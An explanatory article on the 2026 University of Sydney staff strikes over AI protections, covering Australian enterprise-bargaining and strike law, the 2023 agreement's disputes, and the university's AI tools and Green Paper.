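# The University of Sydney staff strikes of 2026 and the dispute over AI protections

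## How Australian universities and unions make workplace agreements

On 22 October 2026 members of the National Tertiary Education Union (NTEU) at the University of Sydney went on strike for 24 hours, their second one-day strike in seven weeks. They wanted enforceable limits on the university's use of artificial intelligence (AI), more secure jobs and a pay rise that kept up with inflation. In a statement that morning, *University of Sydney Staff on Strike as Management Drags Feet* (2026), NTEU NSW argued that the university should protect its commitments to staff through "enforceable rights in the Enterprise Agreement" rather than policies that management can rewrite.

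An enterprise agreement is a legally enforceable contract that sets pay and conditions for the staff of one employer. Sydney's last agreement had passed its expiry date in June 2026, and the university and its unions were negotiating the next. Australian law protects strikers almost exclusively during such negotiations. The dispute over AI therefore became one about the wording of the agreement, and the rules for making agreements determined when staff could strike and over what issues.

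### The parties

The University of Sydney is a large public university that had roughly 8,700 staff at the end of 2022. That figure is inferred from the Fair Work Commission's *The University of Sydney Enterprise Agreement 2023-2026* (2023), which equates 3.8 per cent of the workforce with 331 people. The agreement covers nearly all staff, whether or not they belong to a union. The main exceptions are the vice-chancellor, other senior executives, deans, and staff who earn at least 1.5 times the top rate on the pay scale.

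Two unions bargain for the staff. The NTEU represents academics and professional staff. "Professional staff" is the university's term for non-academic employees such as administrators, librarians and technicians. The Community and Public Sector Union's New South Wales branch for state employees, CPSU NSW, represents only professional staff.

NTEU NSW calls the Sydney branch the largest in Australia but gives no membership figure, so strike turnout is the nearest guide to its size. The News International's *2,000 staff strike as University of Sydney AI trust hits 0%* (2026) reported that roughly 2,000 members stopped work on 2 September, which would be a little under a quarter of the 2022 workforce. Turnout is a poor measure of membership, since some members work on strike days. Rally attendance is even less reliable because crowds include non-members. World Socialist Web Site's *Australia*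 (2026), a report critical of the union's leadership, put the October crowd at around 400, including students and supporters.

Over both sides sits the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. It authorises strike ballots, hears disputes and approves finished agreements.

### From an expired agreement to a strike

Every agreement has a nominal expiry date. Section 417 of the *Fair Work Act 2009* (Federal Register of Legislation, March 2026 compilation), the main federal employment law, bans employees and their union from organising or taking industrial action until that date has passed. A court can grant an injunction against anyone who does. Sydney's agreement took effect in August 2023 with a nominal expiry date of 1 June 2026, so for almost three years staff could not lawfully strike over anything the university did with AI.

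Unions have long objected to this. *Industrial action*, a guide for workers from Australian Unions, says the International Labour Organization has repeatedly found Australia's strike laws in breach of international obligations and wants workers to be free to strike outside disputes over agreements as well.

The expiry date is nominal because the old agreement stays in force until the Fair Work Commission terminates it or a new instrument replaces it, as the Commission explained in *Association of Professional Engineers, Scientists and Managers, Australia v Ulan West Operations* (2025). Sydney staff therefore kept their leave, redundancy terms and consultation rights through the winter and spring of 2026. But an expired agreement has usually run out of scheduled pay rises, so staff lose real pay each month they go without a new one while prices rise. In Solidarity's *Sydney Uni struggle wrapped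 up, but much more to fight on*, Sophie Cotton, a member of the branch committee, listed the cost of living first among the reasons members settled in 2023, after a 2.1 per cent pay rise over 22 months of talks.

Bargaining opens with a log of claims, the union's list of demands. The Sydney log included demands for a 20 per cent pay rise, 17 per cent superannuation (employer pension contributions) for casual staff, and protection against "any adverse effects" of AI systems at work, as quoted by David Llewellyn-Smith in *Let AI destroy university Luddites* (2026), an unsympathetic opinion piece in MacroBusiness. The employer must tell staff they have a right to representation, and a union automatically bargains for its members unless they appoint someone else.

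Both sides then have to bargain in good faith. They must attend meetings, disclose relevant information, respond to proposals within a reasonable time and genuinely consider them. Neither has to concede anything. The law allows a university to refuse an AI clause outright, giving its reasons, and a union to refuse to settle without one.

If talks stall, the union can ask the Commission for a protected action ballot, a secret vote of its members at that employer on specified forms of action. The Commission aims to decide the request within two days, and must grant it if the union has been genuinely trying to reach an agreement. The Commission also calls the two sides to a mediation or conciliation conference. The ballot authorises a strike only if at least half of the members on the roll vote and more than half of the valid votes are in favour.

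The authority lapses unless members begin the action within 30 days of the ballot result or the Commission extends the period. The Commission granted the Australian Workers' Union an extension after a ballot declared on 27 July 2026, and the employer did not object, according to FairWorkMate's *Application by The Australian Workers' Union (002N)* (2026). Solidarity reports that the Sydney branch's stop-work meetings in the last bargaining round lost their legal protection because the union had not held any within the 30 days.

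Once it has the result, the union must give the employer at least three working days' written notice of the action and its starting day. A strike that meets all these conditions is protected industrial action. Under section 415 of the Fair Work Act, nobody can sue over protected action under state or territory law, except for defamation or where the action involves injury, wilful or reckless damage to property, or the unlawful taking or use of property. If the action is unprotected, the Commission must order it to stop.

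A strike about AI must meet two further conditions to be protected. The union's claims must concern what the Act calls permitted matters, chiefly the relationship between employer and employees. A demand about how a chatbot changes a tutor's workload fits easily, but a demand that the university drop a supplier because staff distrust the company would be harder to fit. The Act also does not protect strikes in pattern bargaining, in which a union seeks common terms from several employers, unless the union is genuinely trying to reach an agreement with each employer based on that employer's circumstances. The NTEU can ask for similar AI clauses across the country, but it has to negotiate them with each university separately.

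An employer must not pay staff for the period of a protected strike, and the union may not ask it to. Each striker therefore loses a day's wages in a 24-hour stoppage. If staff refuse only some duties, the employer can dock part of their pay or, after giving notice, refuse the remaining work and pay them nothing.

The Commission may also suspend or terminate protected action that is causing significant economic harm to the employer and its employees, but only if the action has been protracted and no settlement is in sight. Two separate days of striking would be unlikely to meet that test. The Commission must suspend or terminate action that endangers people's safety, health or welfare. It must also suspend action that hurts the employer or staff and threatens significant harm to third parties, who at a university would mostly be students. Suspension only pauses a dispute, but after termination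 the two sides have 21 days to settle, or 42 if they jointly ask for longer, before a Full Bench of the Commission sets the remaining terms.

### From a settlement to a new agreement

Most disputes end in an in-principle agreement, a settlement between negotiators that still needs full drafting, a staff vote and the Commission's approval. Everyone the agreement would cover can vote, including staff who aren't union members, and it passes with a majority of valid votes. Solidarity reports that at Sydney in 2023, 80 per cent of union members who voted were for accepting management's offer, and 96.5 per cent then supported the agreement in the all-staff ballot. The employer decides when to call an all-staff ballot and does not need the unions' consent, so it can put an offer they have rejected to a staff vote.

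The Commission then checks, among other things, that staff genuinely agreed and that they would be better off overall than under the relevant awards, which set the legal minimums for an industry. The check is usually quick. In 2023 Deputy President Boyce accepted written undertakings from the university and approved the agreement on 10 August, and it took effect a week later. The ban on strikes applied again from the day of approval.

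### When the Commission can impose terms

Before June 2023, the Fair Work Commission had little power to end a bargaining stalemate. Outside low-paid bargaining and terminated strikes, it could set terms only if one side had committed serious and sustained breaches of the Commission's bargaining orders. The Secure Jobs, Better Pay Act of 2022 introduced a new procedure for resolving "intractable" disputes, which took effect on 6 June 2023 (Fair Work Commission, *Intractable bargaining*, 2023). The labour lawyer Andrew Stewart lists easier resolution of these disputes among the Act's main reforms in *Supplement for Stewart's Guide to Employment Law 7th Edition* (2025).

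Either side can now apply to the Commission for an intractable bargaining declaration. The Commission must already have tried to help with the dispute, and the applicant must have taken part. There must be no reasonable prospect of agreement without a declaration, and making one must be reasonable in all the circumstances, taking into account the views of everyone involved in the bargaining. Nine months must also have passed since the old agreement's nominal expiry or since bargaining formally began, whichever is later. The Commission's Ulan West decision quotes these tests in full.

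Counting from 1 June 2026, no declaration was possible at Sydney before March 2027, so neither management nor the unions could have used one to cut short the September and October strikes.

A declaration removes the legal protection for strikes and other industrial action over the agreement. It stays in operation until a new agreement or a workplace determination, which is a set of terms imposed by the Fair Work Commission, covers the employer. The Commission can first allow more time for talks, as it did in *Transport Workers' Union of Australia v Cleanaway Operations Pty Ltd* (2024), where it gave the parties 21 days. If they still cannot agree, it writes a determination containing the terms they have settled and its own decision on the rest. Staff do not vote on the determination, and they cannot lawfully strike again until its nominal expiry date.

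A lawyer named Shanahan told HR Leader, a trade publication, that determinations help employers by preventing further industrial action and resolving disputes faster. Solidarity described the same rule as a reason Sydney's union officials pressed members to settle in 2023. But a determination can also help a union that is too weak to win a clause by striking. The Deputy President who first heard the Ulan West case observed that the new rules let a party withhold its consent in the hope of a better result from arbitration, and thought Parliament had intended this to help parties with weaker bargaining power.

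The process can take years. The union in that case, which represents supervisors at a coal mine, began bargaining in December 2021 and applied for a declaration in July 2024. The Deputy President refused it in June 2025. In November 2025, nearly four years after the talks began, a Full Bench allowed the union's appeal and sent the application back for another decision.

Parliament changed the Commission's powers again in 2026. On most matters, the Commission already could not impose terms worse than the old agreement's. VGSO's *Key changes to Fair Work Act and Fair Work Commission procedures*, a briefing from the Victorian government's solicitors, lists four exceptions: disputes, flexibility, consultation and union delegates' rights. According to MinterEllison's *Latest industrial reforms*, an amendment proposed by the Greens removed these exceptions. The Fair Work Ombudsman's *Building Cooperative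 Workplaces reforms* (2026) gives the starting date as 7 July 2026, five weeks after Sydney's agreement expired.

The amendment matters at Sydney because the NTEU accuses management of trying to weaken staff rights when the university restructures. The university can no longer use arbitration to obtain a consultation term less favourable to staff than the existing one, but it could still obtain one by persuading a majority of staff to vote for it. The amendment does less for the union's AI claims because it preserves existing rights, and the union would have to convince the Commission to add anything new.

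### Why it matters where a promise sits

A university's promise about AI has a very different legal effect in an enterprise agreement than in a policy, even if the wording is identical.

The 2023 agreement defines a policy as one "introduced, altered or replaced by the University from time to time". Under clause 14, policies, guidelines, procedures and codes of conduct are not part of the agreement, so the university can change them on its own authority. The union's complaint that management can do so "at any time" is nearly true, but the same clause requires the university to consult a joint committee with union-nominated members and go through its collegial processes before making a policy change that would have a significant and substantial impact on employment matters. Skipping that step would breach the agreement, but the university can go ahead without the committee's support, because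 the agreement's definitions specify that "Consultation does not necessarily mean that agreement can be reached".

To change the agreement itself during its life, the university would need a majority of affected staff and the Commission's approval.

Enforcement also differs, because breaching an enterprise agreement breaches the Fair Work Act. An affected employee, a union covered by the agreement or an inspector from the Fair Work Ombudsman, the federal enforcement agency, can take the employer to court. The court can order the employer to comply, compensate those who lost out and pay a civil penalty up to a statutory maximum. Most disputes don't reach court, because agreements must contain a procedure for settling disputes about their terms, ending with the Commission or another independent person.

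An employer that breaks its own policy faces no such penalty. An employee can sometimes sue for damages by arguing that the policy is part of their employment contract, but that depends on the policy's wording, and the employee has to prove a loss. A lecturer whose head of school ignored a policy on AI marking tools would have trouble proving a loss.

A promise in an agreement can be enforceable but still weak. If a clause obliges the university to consult staff about AI, staff have a remedy when it fails to do so, but the university can still automate a decision after consulting them. One of the NTEU's demands is a clause requiring a person to take part in any decision involving AI, which would prevent the university from fully automating such decisions even after consultation.

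### What the law already requires when technology changes jobs

Section 205 of the Fair Work Act requires every enterprise agreement to include a consultation term. The term must oblige the employer to consult employees about any major workplace change likely to have a significant effect on them, and about changes to their regular rosters or ordinary hours. It must also let employees have a representative. If the parties leave the term out, a model term applies automatically.

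New technology can count as major change, since the standard clause in Australia's awards lists it alongside changes in production, program, organisation and structure. This minimum is weak because the employer only has to consult once it has made a *definite decision*, and by then a university may have signed the contract and switched the software on. Gradual change is even harder to catch, because an AI tool that takes over a tenth of a job each year may never produce a single change that anyone would call major. Sydney's 2023 agreement has a fuller change management clause than the minimum, with a preliminary stage before two stages of consultation and a review afterwards.

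An employer that decides to dismiss 15 or more people for economic, technological, structural or similar reasons must notify Centrelink, the federal welfare agency, and the relevant unions. It must also give the unions a chance to discuss how to avoid the dismissals or reduce their effects. If it fails to notify or consult the unions, the Commission can make orders against it.

An employer can defeat an individual's unfair dismissal claim by showing that the dismissal was a genuine redundancy, meaning that it no longer needs anyone to do the job because its operations have changed. Such a change could include handing the work to software. The defence fails if the employer ignored a duty to consult about the redundancy under an award or enterprise agreement, or if it could reasonably have redeployed the person. The defence can still succeed if the employer broke a promise to consult that appears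 only in a policy, which gives staff another reason to want such promises in the agreement.

Independently of bargaining, New South Wales's Work Health and Safety Act requires employers to consult workers, so far as is reasonably practicable, when proposing changes that may affect their health or safety. This includes psychological health, so the duty can cover software that increases workloads or monitors staff closely. In November 2025 the state government introduced a bill that expressly covers digital work systems, including AI. Its central duty is to ensure that the way these systems allocate work does not put people's health and safety at risk. Safety law of this kind covers overwork and surveillance, but not whether a university may replace a tutor with a chatbot.

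## The 2023 agreement and the disputes it left

In 2026, most of Sydney staff's protection against AI taking over their work came from an enterprise agreement they had accepted in 2023. The union negotiated for about two years and struck for nine days, then split over whether to settle. By the time bargaining reopened, the union was accusing the university of breaking two of its promises in the agreement.

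### Nine strike days and a close vote

Talks began in mid-2021, but members did not vote to authorise industrial action until April 2022, according to Red Flag, a socialist newspaper that backed the union's Fightback faction. The last three of the nine strike days were 9 March, 31 March and 5 April 2023, so all nine fell within about a year. Accounts of the length of the talks range from 21 months to "almost 24", depending on the start and end dates used. Honi Soit, the student newspaper, called them the longest in the university's history.

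Each side blamed the other for the delay. The provost, Annamarie Jagose, told staff that the round had been "unnecessarily protracted" and that many would be impatient to accept the offer, Times Higher Education's *‘Game-playing’ claims as Australian employment negotiations drag* (2023) reported. Union negotiators objected to dealing with Stuart Pill, a partner at the law firm Clayton Utz, who did most of the talking for management and took the union's replies back to a committee of senior managers. The university said it was not unusual to have a specialist lawyer on the team. According to Times Higher Education's *Process as irksome as proposal, as Sydney staff strike again* (2023), the negotiators thought they were close to a deal when management proposed moving up to 30 per cent of permanent teaching and research staff into roles with 70 per cent teaching. The university had also just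 published a surplus of A$1.05 billion, which made its appeals for restraint less persuasive.

On 18 April 2023 a majority of the branch committee asked a members' meeting to approve another strike from 1 to 3 May. Members refused, then passed a motion from the committee's minority, moved by John Buchanan, that accepted management's package as "an acceptable framework to finalise negotiations". The motion left open the final drafting and questions about teaching-only workloads and First Nations employment.

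Two of the three sets of figures reported for the strike vote agree. Solidarity's *New sector benchmark, but NTEU officials scupper fantastic Sydney Uni fight* and Green Left's *Sydney Uni NTEU votes to end historic strike campaign, but fight continues* both gave 364 votes to 290 against striking. Red Flag gave 52 per cent against and 42 per cent in favour, with 6 per cent abstaining, at a meeting of 700. The 364 to 290 count omits about 42 abstentions, which would bring the total to about 696 and make the shares 52 and 42 per cent.

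The third count, from the World Socialist Web Site (2023), does not match the other two. It has 337 votes against the strike motion, 245 in favour and 40 abstentions, a total of 622. The site may have used a partial tally, though it gave no explanation. All three counts show the strike motion losing clearly, but none covers the settlement motion that followed.

### Pay and teaching-only roles

The agreement that the Fair Work Commission approved in August 2023 provided for four pay rises: 4.6 per cent at the start, 3.75 per cent in July 2024, 3.75 per cent in July 2025 and 4 per cent in June 2026. The compounded increase was 17.1 per cent, which raised the salary of a lecturer on the lowest step from $113,184 to $132,533. Staff also received a one-off payment of $2,000, and had already received a 2.1 per cent rise in July 2022. The last rise was due on 1 June 2026, the day the agreement nominally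 expired, so no further rises were scheduled while the parties negotiated a replacement.

Solidarity credited the campaign with adding 1.5 percentage points to management's offer, but described the result as a pay rise below inflation. In 2023, when inflation was 7 per cent, Red Flag forecast that a professional employee on $87,000 would lose about $20,000 in real terms by 2026.

The harder argument was over teaching-only roles, which the agreement calls "education focused". Academics at Sydney usually spend 40 per cent of their working time on teaching, 40 per cent on research and 20 per cent on administration. In an education-focused role, teaching can take up to 70 per cent, with at least 20 per cent for scholarship or research and 10 per cent for administration and outside engagement. "Teaching-only" is therefore a slight exaggeration, although academics in these roles complain that teaching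 crowds out their other work.

The university can fill up to 25 per cent of its continuing and fixed-term academic jobs this way, measured in full-time equivalents and excluding research-only staff. The union had wanted a 20 per cent cap and a 60 per cent teaching load. It did get staff the right to apply to move to a teaching and research job after four years, instead of the five management had offered. A dean and a deputy vice-chancellor must be satisfied that the applicant meets the requirements. New appointees at the junior levels teach less for their first two years.

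The size of this expansion depends on the baseline. Times Higher Education described it as a threefold increase in the number of roles the university could advertise under the previous agreement. Red Flag compared 650 possible posts with 120, a more than fivefold increase.

The union had helped to create the roles it was now trying to limit. Red Flag cites research led by James Goodman of the University of Technology Sydney that traces them to a 2012 proposal by the NTEU's national office for reducing casual employment. In March 2022 the Sydney branch amended its log of claims, which by Red Flag's account made many more of these roles possible.

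The remedy made some sense. A union fact sheet quoted in the same article estimates that academics with the usual 40:40:20 split did 70 per cent of the teaching at Sydney in 2000 but only 40 per cent by 2020, as casual employment grew. A permanent job with 20 per cent for scholarship is a large improvement for a casual tutor with no paid research time and no guarantee of work next semester. But it threatens colleagues who already have 40 per cent for research, because management could restructure a department and replace their jobs with the new kind. Federal funding changes had increased that risk. The higher education researcher Andrew Norton argued that they put pressure on universities to cut academics' research time, because they separated money for teaching from money for research.

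The agreement also introduced PhD fellows, doctoral students on part-time teaching contracts of two to three years. Red Flag complained that the draft set no limit on their number. The final text limits them to the equivalent of 70 full-time jobs, which would be about 350 people working the typical one day a week.

### Redundancy and technological change

In 2023, management committed to using forced redundancies "only as a last resort", after considering measures such as voluntary redundancy, natural attrition and redeployment. Someone whose position is cut gets 12 weeks' notice and can ask a committee with an external chair to review the decision, but the committee can only make recommendations.

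Severance pay differs between the two groups of staff. A 42-year-old academic with nine years' service would receive 45 weeks' salary, while a librarian of the same age and service would receive 23. In 2026 the union made equal redundancy pay one of its claims.

Until 1 June 2026, the 2023 agreement allowed professional staff whose jobs were abolished to get nine months' notice in total while the university looked for another job for them. This commitment excluded the most senior grades and highly specialised roles, and after that date it covered only people already in the process. Most of the agreement stayed in force after its nominal expiry, but professional staff whose jobs the university abolished during the 2026 dispute no longer had this protection.

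The change management clause is the most relevant to AI. When the university proposes a change to its "programs, organisation, structure or technology", it must consult the staff directly affected if the effects on them would probably be significant. Significant effects include dismissals, outsourcing, changes in the skills required and the reallocation of a large share of someone's duties. The clause does not name AI, but "technology" is broad enough to cover it. The duty to consult also begins when a change is proposed, earlier than under the standard clause in awards, which applies only after a definite decision.

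For a change affecting more than one person, management must publish a draft proposal setting out its purpose and its implications for jobs and workloads. It must then respond to feedback with reasons, issue a revised proposal, consult again and publish a final plan. A review follows within 6 to 12 months. The university is also required to hold a preliminary stage, but only "usually".

The clause would plainly apply if the university decided to have a chatbot answer student enquiries and to halve the team that now does so. If it instead gave every employee an AI assistant, management could argue that the change had no significant effect on anyone in particular, even if staff were gradually expected to produce more. Staff might also see little of the reasoning behind a purchase, because the university can withhold reports that are commercial in confidence. The university can still go ahead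 with a change after consulting staff.

If staff or their union formally dispute whether the university has followed the agreement, the university must not change the matter in dispute until the dispute procedure is finished. This could delay an AI system for months, but it would not prevent redundancies in the meantime.

Casual staff get much less from these provisions. The redundancy terms exclude them, so a tutor whose classes went to an automated system could receive no further work and no severance pay. The Fair Work Ombudsman (2024) put the university's workforce at about 16,000 in April 2024, of whom some 6,080, or 38 per cent, were casual. The agreement implies a total of 8,700 for 2022, which therefore probably leaves out casuals. The roughly 2,000 people reported to have struck in September 2026 would be one in eight of the 16,000.

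### The fight over 330 jobs

Two clauses in the 2023 agreement were supposed to reduce this reliance on casual work. In one, the university agreed to advertise 330 new continuing academic positions within three years, 110 in teaching and research and 220 education focused. It reserved 55 of each for long-term casual and fixed-term staff. In the other, it agreed to take "all reasonable steps" towards a 20 per cent reduction in the casual share of the academic workforce, also over three years.

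The clause requires the university to aim to cut the casual share of academic work by a fifth from its 2022 level. Green Left reported that the pro-strike group had summarised this as a commitment that casuals would make up only 20 per cent of academics. The target would be 20 per cent only if casuals did 25 per cent of academic work in 2022; if they did 40 per cent, it would be 32 per cent.

The three years ended in mid-August 2026. Two weeks later Peter Chen, speaking for the branch, said the union was in the Fair Work Commission because management had "failed to fill 90 of the 330 new roles" and had missed the casual target (McNamara, 2026). In its statement in the same article, *Thousands of USYD staff to strike over alleged AI dispute*, the university discussed the timing of the strike and its own approach to AI but did not answer either allegation. There is no public report of a decision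 or settlement in the case.

Even if Chen's figures are right, the union may not win. The agreement obliges the university to *advertise* 330 positions, and a post that it advertised but could not fill would arguably count. The union can reply that the same clause opens with a commitment to "increasing continuing academic positions", and that an unfilled post does not increase them. The 330-job commitment also has an escape clause for exceptional and unforeseen damage to the university's finances, including from lost government funding and falling enrolments. The union's case on casual work is harder, because missing the target is not in itself a breach. The union would need to identify a reasonable step that management failed to take.

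Casual employment across Australian universities fell slightly in the same period. Changes at individual universities ranged from a 50 per cent reduction to a 24 per cent increase, according to Norton's analysis, reported in Times Higher Education's *Staff numbers up, casualisation down at Australian universities*. At least one university therefore made a large cut, although this alone does not prove that Sydney could reasonably have done the same.

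The agreement lets the union take the complaint to the Commission, which can try conciliation and then impose a binding decision. But the case depends on the meaning of a few words that negotiators accepted in 2023. A dispute over a promise to take "reasonable steps" to keep humans involved in AI decisions would likewise depend on how "reasonable" is interpreted.

### Why the settlement still divides the branch

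Most members eventually accepted the deal, and staff as a whole approved it overwhelmingly. The activists who had wanted to keep striking thought national officials had frightened members into settling. At the April meeting, Damien Cahill, the NTEU's general secretary, warned that management might put its offer directly to all staff, or that the dispute might end in arbitration under the new law on intractable bargaining.

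The first danger was real but probably overstated. In the preceding months, only 28 per cent of voters at Curtin University and 19 per cent at Newcastle had accepted offers without union backing. Sydney staff had rejected such an offer in the previous bargaining round, by 61 per cent according to Solidarity. Cahill replied that Sydney's management could truthfully call its offer better than any the union had endorsed elsewhere. The 96.5 per cent vote for the final agreement does not show whether staff would have accepted an offer without union backing, because the union recommended that agreement.

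Solidarity objected that the arbitration law was not yet in force, but it was due to start only seven weeks later, and the talks had long passed the nine-month minimum. Red Flag made the better objection, that an application could take many months or even years and members could keep striking in the meantime. The Ulan West case later proved Red Flag right about the delay.

The legal argument reflected a deeper disagreement about the union's strength. Buchanan told the meeting that moving management further would take "an industrial campaign the likes of which we have never seen". Fightback agreed that isolated strike days were too weak, but concluded that the union should have struck longer and more often. Solidarity's supporters in the Rank and File Action group also wanted the campaign to continue, but they valued its gains so far, including five days' sick pay for casuals and a 14 per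 cent rise in union membership. Fightback accused them of helping to delay earlier strikes.

By the strike of 22 October 2026, Buchanan was speaking for the branch as its president, a title McNamara had given Chen at the start of September. Buchanan had moved the 2023 settlement and was now defending a strike. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the 2023 argument had been about whether members could win more at that point.

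The old division had also resurfaced over pay. Red Flag's *Union members at Sydney University vote for a 25 percent wage rise* presented the vote as a challenge to a cap on wage claims the NTEU's national council had imposed in October 2025, with 39 per cent of the council opposed. Before the first strike, HRD's *University of Sydney staff to strike over AI concerns* reported a claim of 20 per cent over three years. The pace of action was closer to what Fightback had criticised than to what it wanted. The branch left seven weeks between its first two strike days in 2026, whereas it had held its last three strike days of 2023 within four weeks.

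## The university's use of AI before the dispute, 2023 to August 2026

In March 2023, when the union held two of the previous round's nine strike days, the university was looking for an AI system that its teachers could control. By September 2026, when staff struck over AI, it had built an AI assistant for teaching, rewritten its assessment rules, introduced chatbots into administration and published proposals to redesign most of its courses.

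Joanne Wright (2024), in *Inquiry into opportunities and impacts for Australia*, told a Senate committee as deputy vice-chancellor for education that the university's approach to AI rested on "an acceptance that this technology will become ubiquitous". The university expected AI to help students and researchers, and also to "enhance the quality and efficiency of our support operations", which professional staff largely carry out.

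### Cogniti

Cogniti, designed by Sydney professor Danny Liu, lets teachers make chatbots for particular classes. The teacher writes instructions in ordinary language and adds information about the subject, and the resulting "agent" answers students' questions at any hour. An agent might teach by asking questions, play a client for students to interview, or comment on drafts before students submit them.

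Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in the story, says the university built Cogniti because no ready-made product met its needs. The university ran Cogniti on OpenAI models such as GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud service, under terms that kept prompts and answers from being used to improve the models. It had therefore relied on OpenAI's technology since Cogniti launched in October 2023, almost three years before it signed its own agreement with OpenAI for ChatGPT Edu.

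Cogniti appears to have spread quickly. Wright reported in May 2024 that Sydney was sharing it with more than 60 universities, schools and other education providers. That November the University of Sydney (2024) counted over 1,000 agents built at Sydney alone. Kerry Holling, the interim chief information officer, later told the research firm ADAPT that more than 5,000 academics used Cogniti. In June 2026 it became available to universities worldwide through Microsoft's online marketplace, according to the University of Sydney's *AI education platform Cogniti goes global on Microsoft Marketplace* (2026).

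Holling's figure probably includes academics at other institutions, since 5,000 users at Sydney alone would mean very wide adoption among both permanent and casual teachers. Yet in August 2026 the university said it was still trying to reach teachers "beyond the early adopters and champions". The number of users is also a poor measure of how much teaching the agents do.

In the University of Sydney's *Cogniti an AI stunt double for teachers wins AFR AI award* (2025), the vice-chancellor, Mark Scott, said that Cogniti "puts educators in control". Teachers do decide what an agent is for and what material it uses, but they do not control how many tutors a faculty hires. One benefit Wright listed was that Cogniti frees up staff time by answering questions about the syllabus. That could mean fewer emails for a salaried lecturer, and less work for a casual tutor whose faculty pays by the hour for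 student consultations.

### The two-lane approach to assessment

The university's best-known response to AI is to divide assessment into two kinds. In "lane 1", which it now calls secure assessment, staff supervise students to confirm that they have learned what the course requires. In "lane 2", or open assessment, which covers most tasks, students may use AI, and teachers are supposed to show them how to use it well.

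The reasoning is that a ban on AI in work done at home is hard to enforce, so a teacher who needs to know what a student can do alone has to watch the student do it. The rest of the coursework can then focus on learning. Wright told the Senate committee that the national higher education regulator had already included the approach in its advice and that other institutions had adopted it.

Sydney announced its AI assessment policy in November 2024. Universitas 21 (2025), a network of research universities, reported that Sydney expected to need another 18 months to two years to complete the assessment reforms. That meant finishing in 2027, so teachers were still rewriting their assessments while the union and management bargained over workload and AI.

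Students must acknowledge their use of AI. The University of Sydney's *Responsible AI use* gives sample wording for naming the tool, reproducing the prompt and explaining how they used the output. If a marker suspects unpermitted or undeclared use, staff may consult a detector made by the software company Turnitin, but its score cannot be the only evidence in a misconduct case.

Teachers have to choose a lane for each task, redesign open tasks so that students learn something even when they use AI, and arrange supervision for secure ones. They also have to coordinate with colleagues, because the university wants secure assessments at a few points across a degree instead of in every subject.

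The university says this will reduce workloads because each task will usually serve one purpose and staff will not need to secure every task. That may prove right once the new system is in place, but the university has not published an estimate of the hours saved, and some of the new formats are time-consuming. For example, the university wants more oral assessment, and a 15-minute oral exam for each student in a class of 200 would take 50 hours, not counting preparation or moderation.

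### AI in administration

The university's legal office worked with internal and external experts to develop Policy Navigator, a chatbot that helps people navigate official policies and procedures. In 2024, the Office of General Counsel responded to proposed federal rules on AI in *USYD response to proposed mandatory AI standards*. It said the university had several general-purpose chatbots and agents but did not consider them risky enough to need legislation.

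The lawyers used the policy chatbot as an example of how risk depends on the user. They thought it could be high risk if released to students without further work, but were comfortable giving it to selected staff such as policy teams, presumably because those staff would recognise a wrong answer. The example supports the union's view that a knowledgeable person should check an AI system's output, although it concerns advice about policies rather than decisions about jobs.

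In April 2024 the university also gave all staff and students access to Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot that it described as a secure environment. The university blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese AI system, on its networks and devices, a decision Universitas 21 attributed to the university's management of privacy and security risks.

In March 2024, the university and Microsoft signed a memorandum of understanding in which they agreed to explore using AI for "operational efficiencies", including in services that answer questions and resolve problems for staff and students. Professional staff do this kind of enquiry work, but Wright's description of the memorandum gives no targets for savings or staffing.

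### The Responsible AI Framework

When the university announced ChatGPT Edu in September 2026, it said an "existing Responsible AI Framework" would govern its use. *University of Sydney gives campus-wide ChatGPT Edu access* (Mitchell, 2026) describes safeguards for privacy, security, ethics and academic integrity, but does not list the framework's principles or identify who makes decisions under it.

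The arrangements that Wright set out in 2024 are the closest guide, though the framework may differ from them. They gave priority to:

- human benefit, agency, expertise and accountability
- weighing potential benefits against risks
- safety and wellbeing
- equitable access
- ethical use across the university's work
- a supportive and collaborative approach to using and governing AI
- "normalising human-AI collaborative work"
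- privacy, data security and transparency.

A Generative AI Steering Committee of university leaders oversaw this work, with support from a group of technical experts. The Office of General Counsel worked closely on the action plan, *USYD response to TEQSA RFI* (2024), that the university sent to the national regulator. Holling later said that the IT and legal teams had written the practical guardrails together, and that staff could use self-assessment tools to judge their own uses of AI without governance causing delays. Students had places on a separate working group on AI in education. Wright did not mention a union representative on any of these bodies.

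The guardrails published by 2024 are mostly instructions to individual users. Staff and students must keep confidential information out of AI systems, must not rely on the accuracy of the output, and must acknowledge their use of AI. They must also check for restrictions from funders or journals, report security incidents and follow any guidance specific to their work. The guardrails do little to restrict the university's decisions as an employer, such as whether to automate a job.

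Wright did not describe a procedure for staff to challenge a decision about AI. The framework almost certainly counts as a policy under the 2023 agreement, so staff could not use the agreement's dispute procedure just because the university had departed from one of its AI principles.

### The Green Paper of August 2026

The University of Sydney's *Education in the age of AI* is the fullest statement of what management wanted AI to change. The university released the 27-page Green Paper, a discussion document, in August 2026, weeks before the first strike. In its launch article, *What Should Education Look Like in the Age of AI?*, the university stressed that the paper was "not a completed strategy" and promised a final version in November.

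The paper's central argument is that a finished essay or report no longer proves that the student learned anything. Universities could once treat good written work as a sign that a student understood the subject, because writing it took sustained effort, but AI can now write it. The university includes exams in this argument, which goes too far if it means supervised exams, since its own remedy is supervised assessment. The university is also concerned that producing such work may no longer prepare graduates for their jobs.

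Citing the OECD, an intergovernmental research organisation, the university also identifies a risk that students do well on tasks with AI's help without developing the underlying ability. It therefore wants students to learn the basics of a discipline partly without AI, then use it more as they advance. Students would eventually progress and graduate by demonstrating what they can do, instead of simply accumulating credit points.

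Six principles guide the proposals:

- **Human capabilities.** Courses should develop abilities such as judgement, creativity and empathy.
- **Connection and community.** AI should take over routine transactions to leave more time for contact between people.
- **Trust.** Employers and the public must be able to believe in a degree, and teachers must control the AI tools they use in teaching.
- **Integrity.** Good course design should make honest work the normal outcome.
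- **Equity.** Everyone needs access to AI tools and help in learning to use them.
- **Relevance.** Education must keep pace with changing careers.

The first principle contains the sentence most relevant to the dispute: "AI should support and enhance, not replace, people and human capability." It comes at the end of a passage about student learning, but "people" is broad enough to include staff. Under the principle of trust, the university calls for "explicit human accountability for AI-informed decisions". This resembles the union's demand for a human in the loop, though the university raises it while discussing student data. Accountability is also a looser requirement, because a manager can be accountable for an automated decision without taking part in it.

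The university applies these principles in five domains. Under *student capability*, it would teach AI skills within each discipline, and the library would run an introductory module for new students. The *learning experience* proposals would change teaching more. AI agents would increasingly introduce topics at each student's own pace, and large lectures would become occasional gatherings to build community or connect students with research and industry. Tutorials, laboratories and workshops would become more important.

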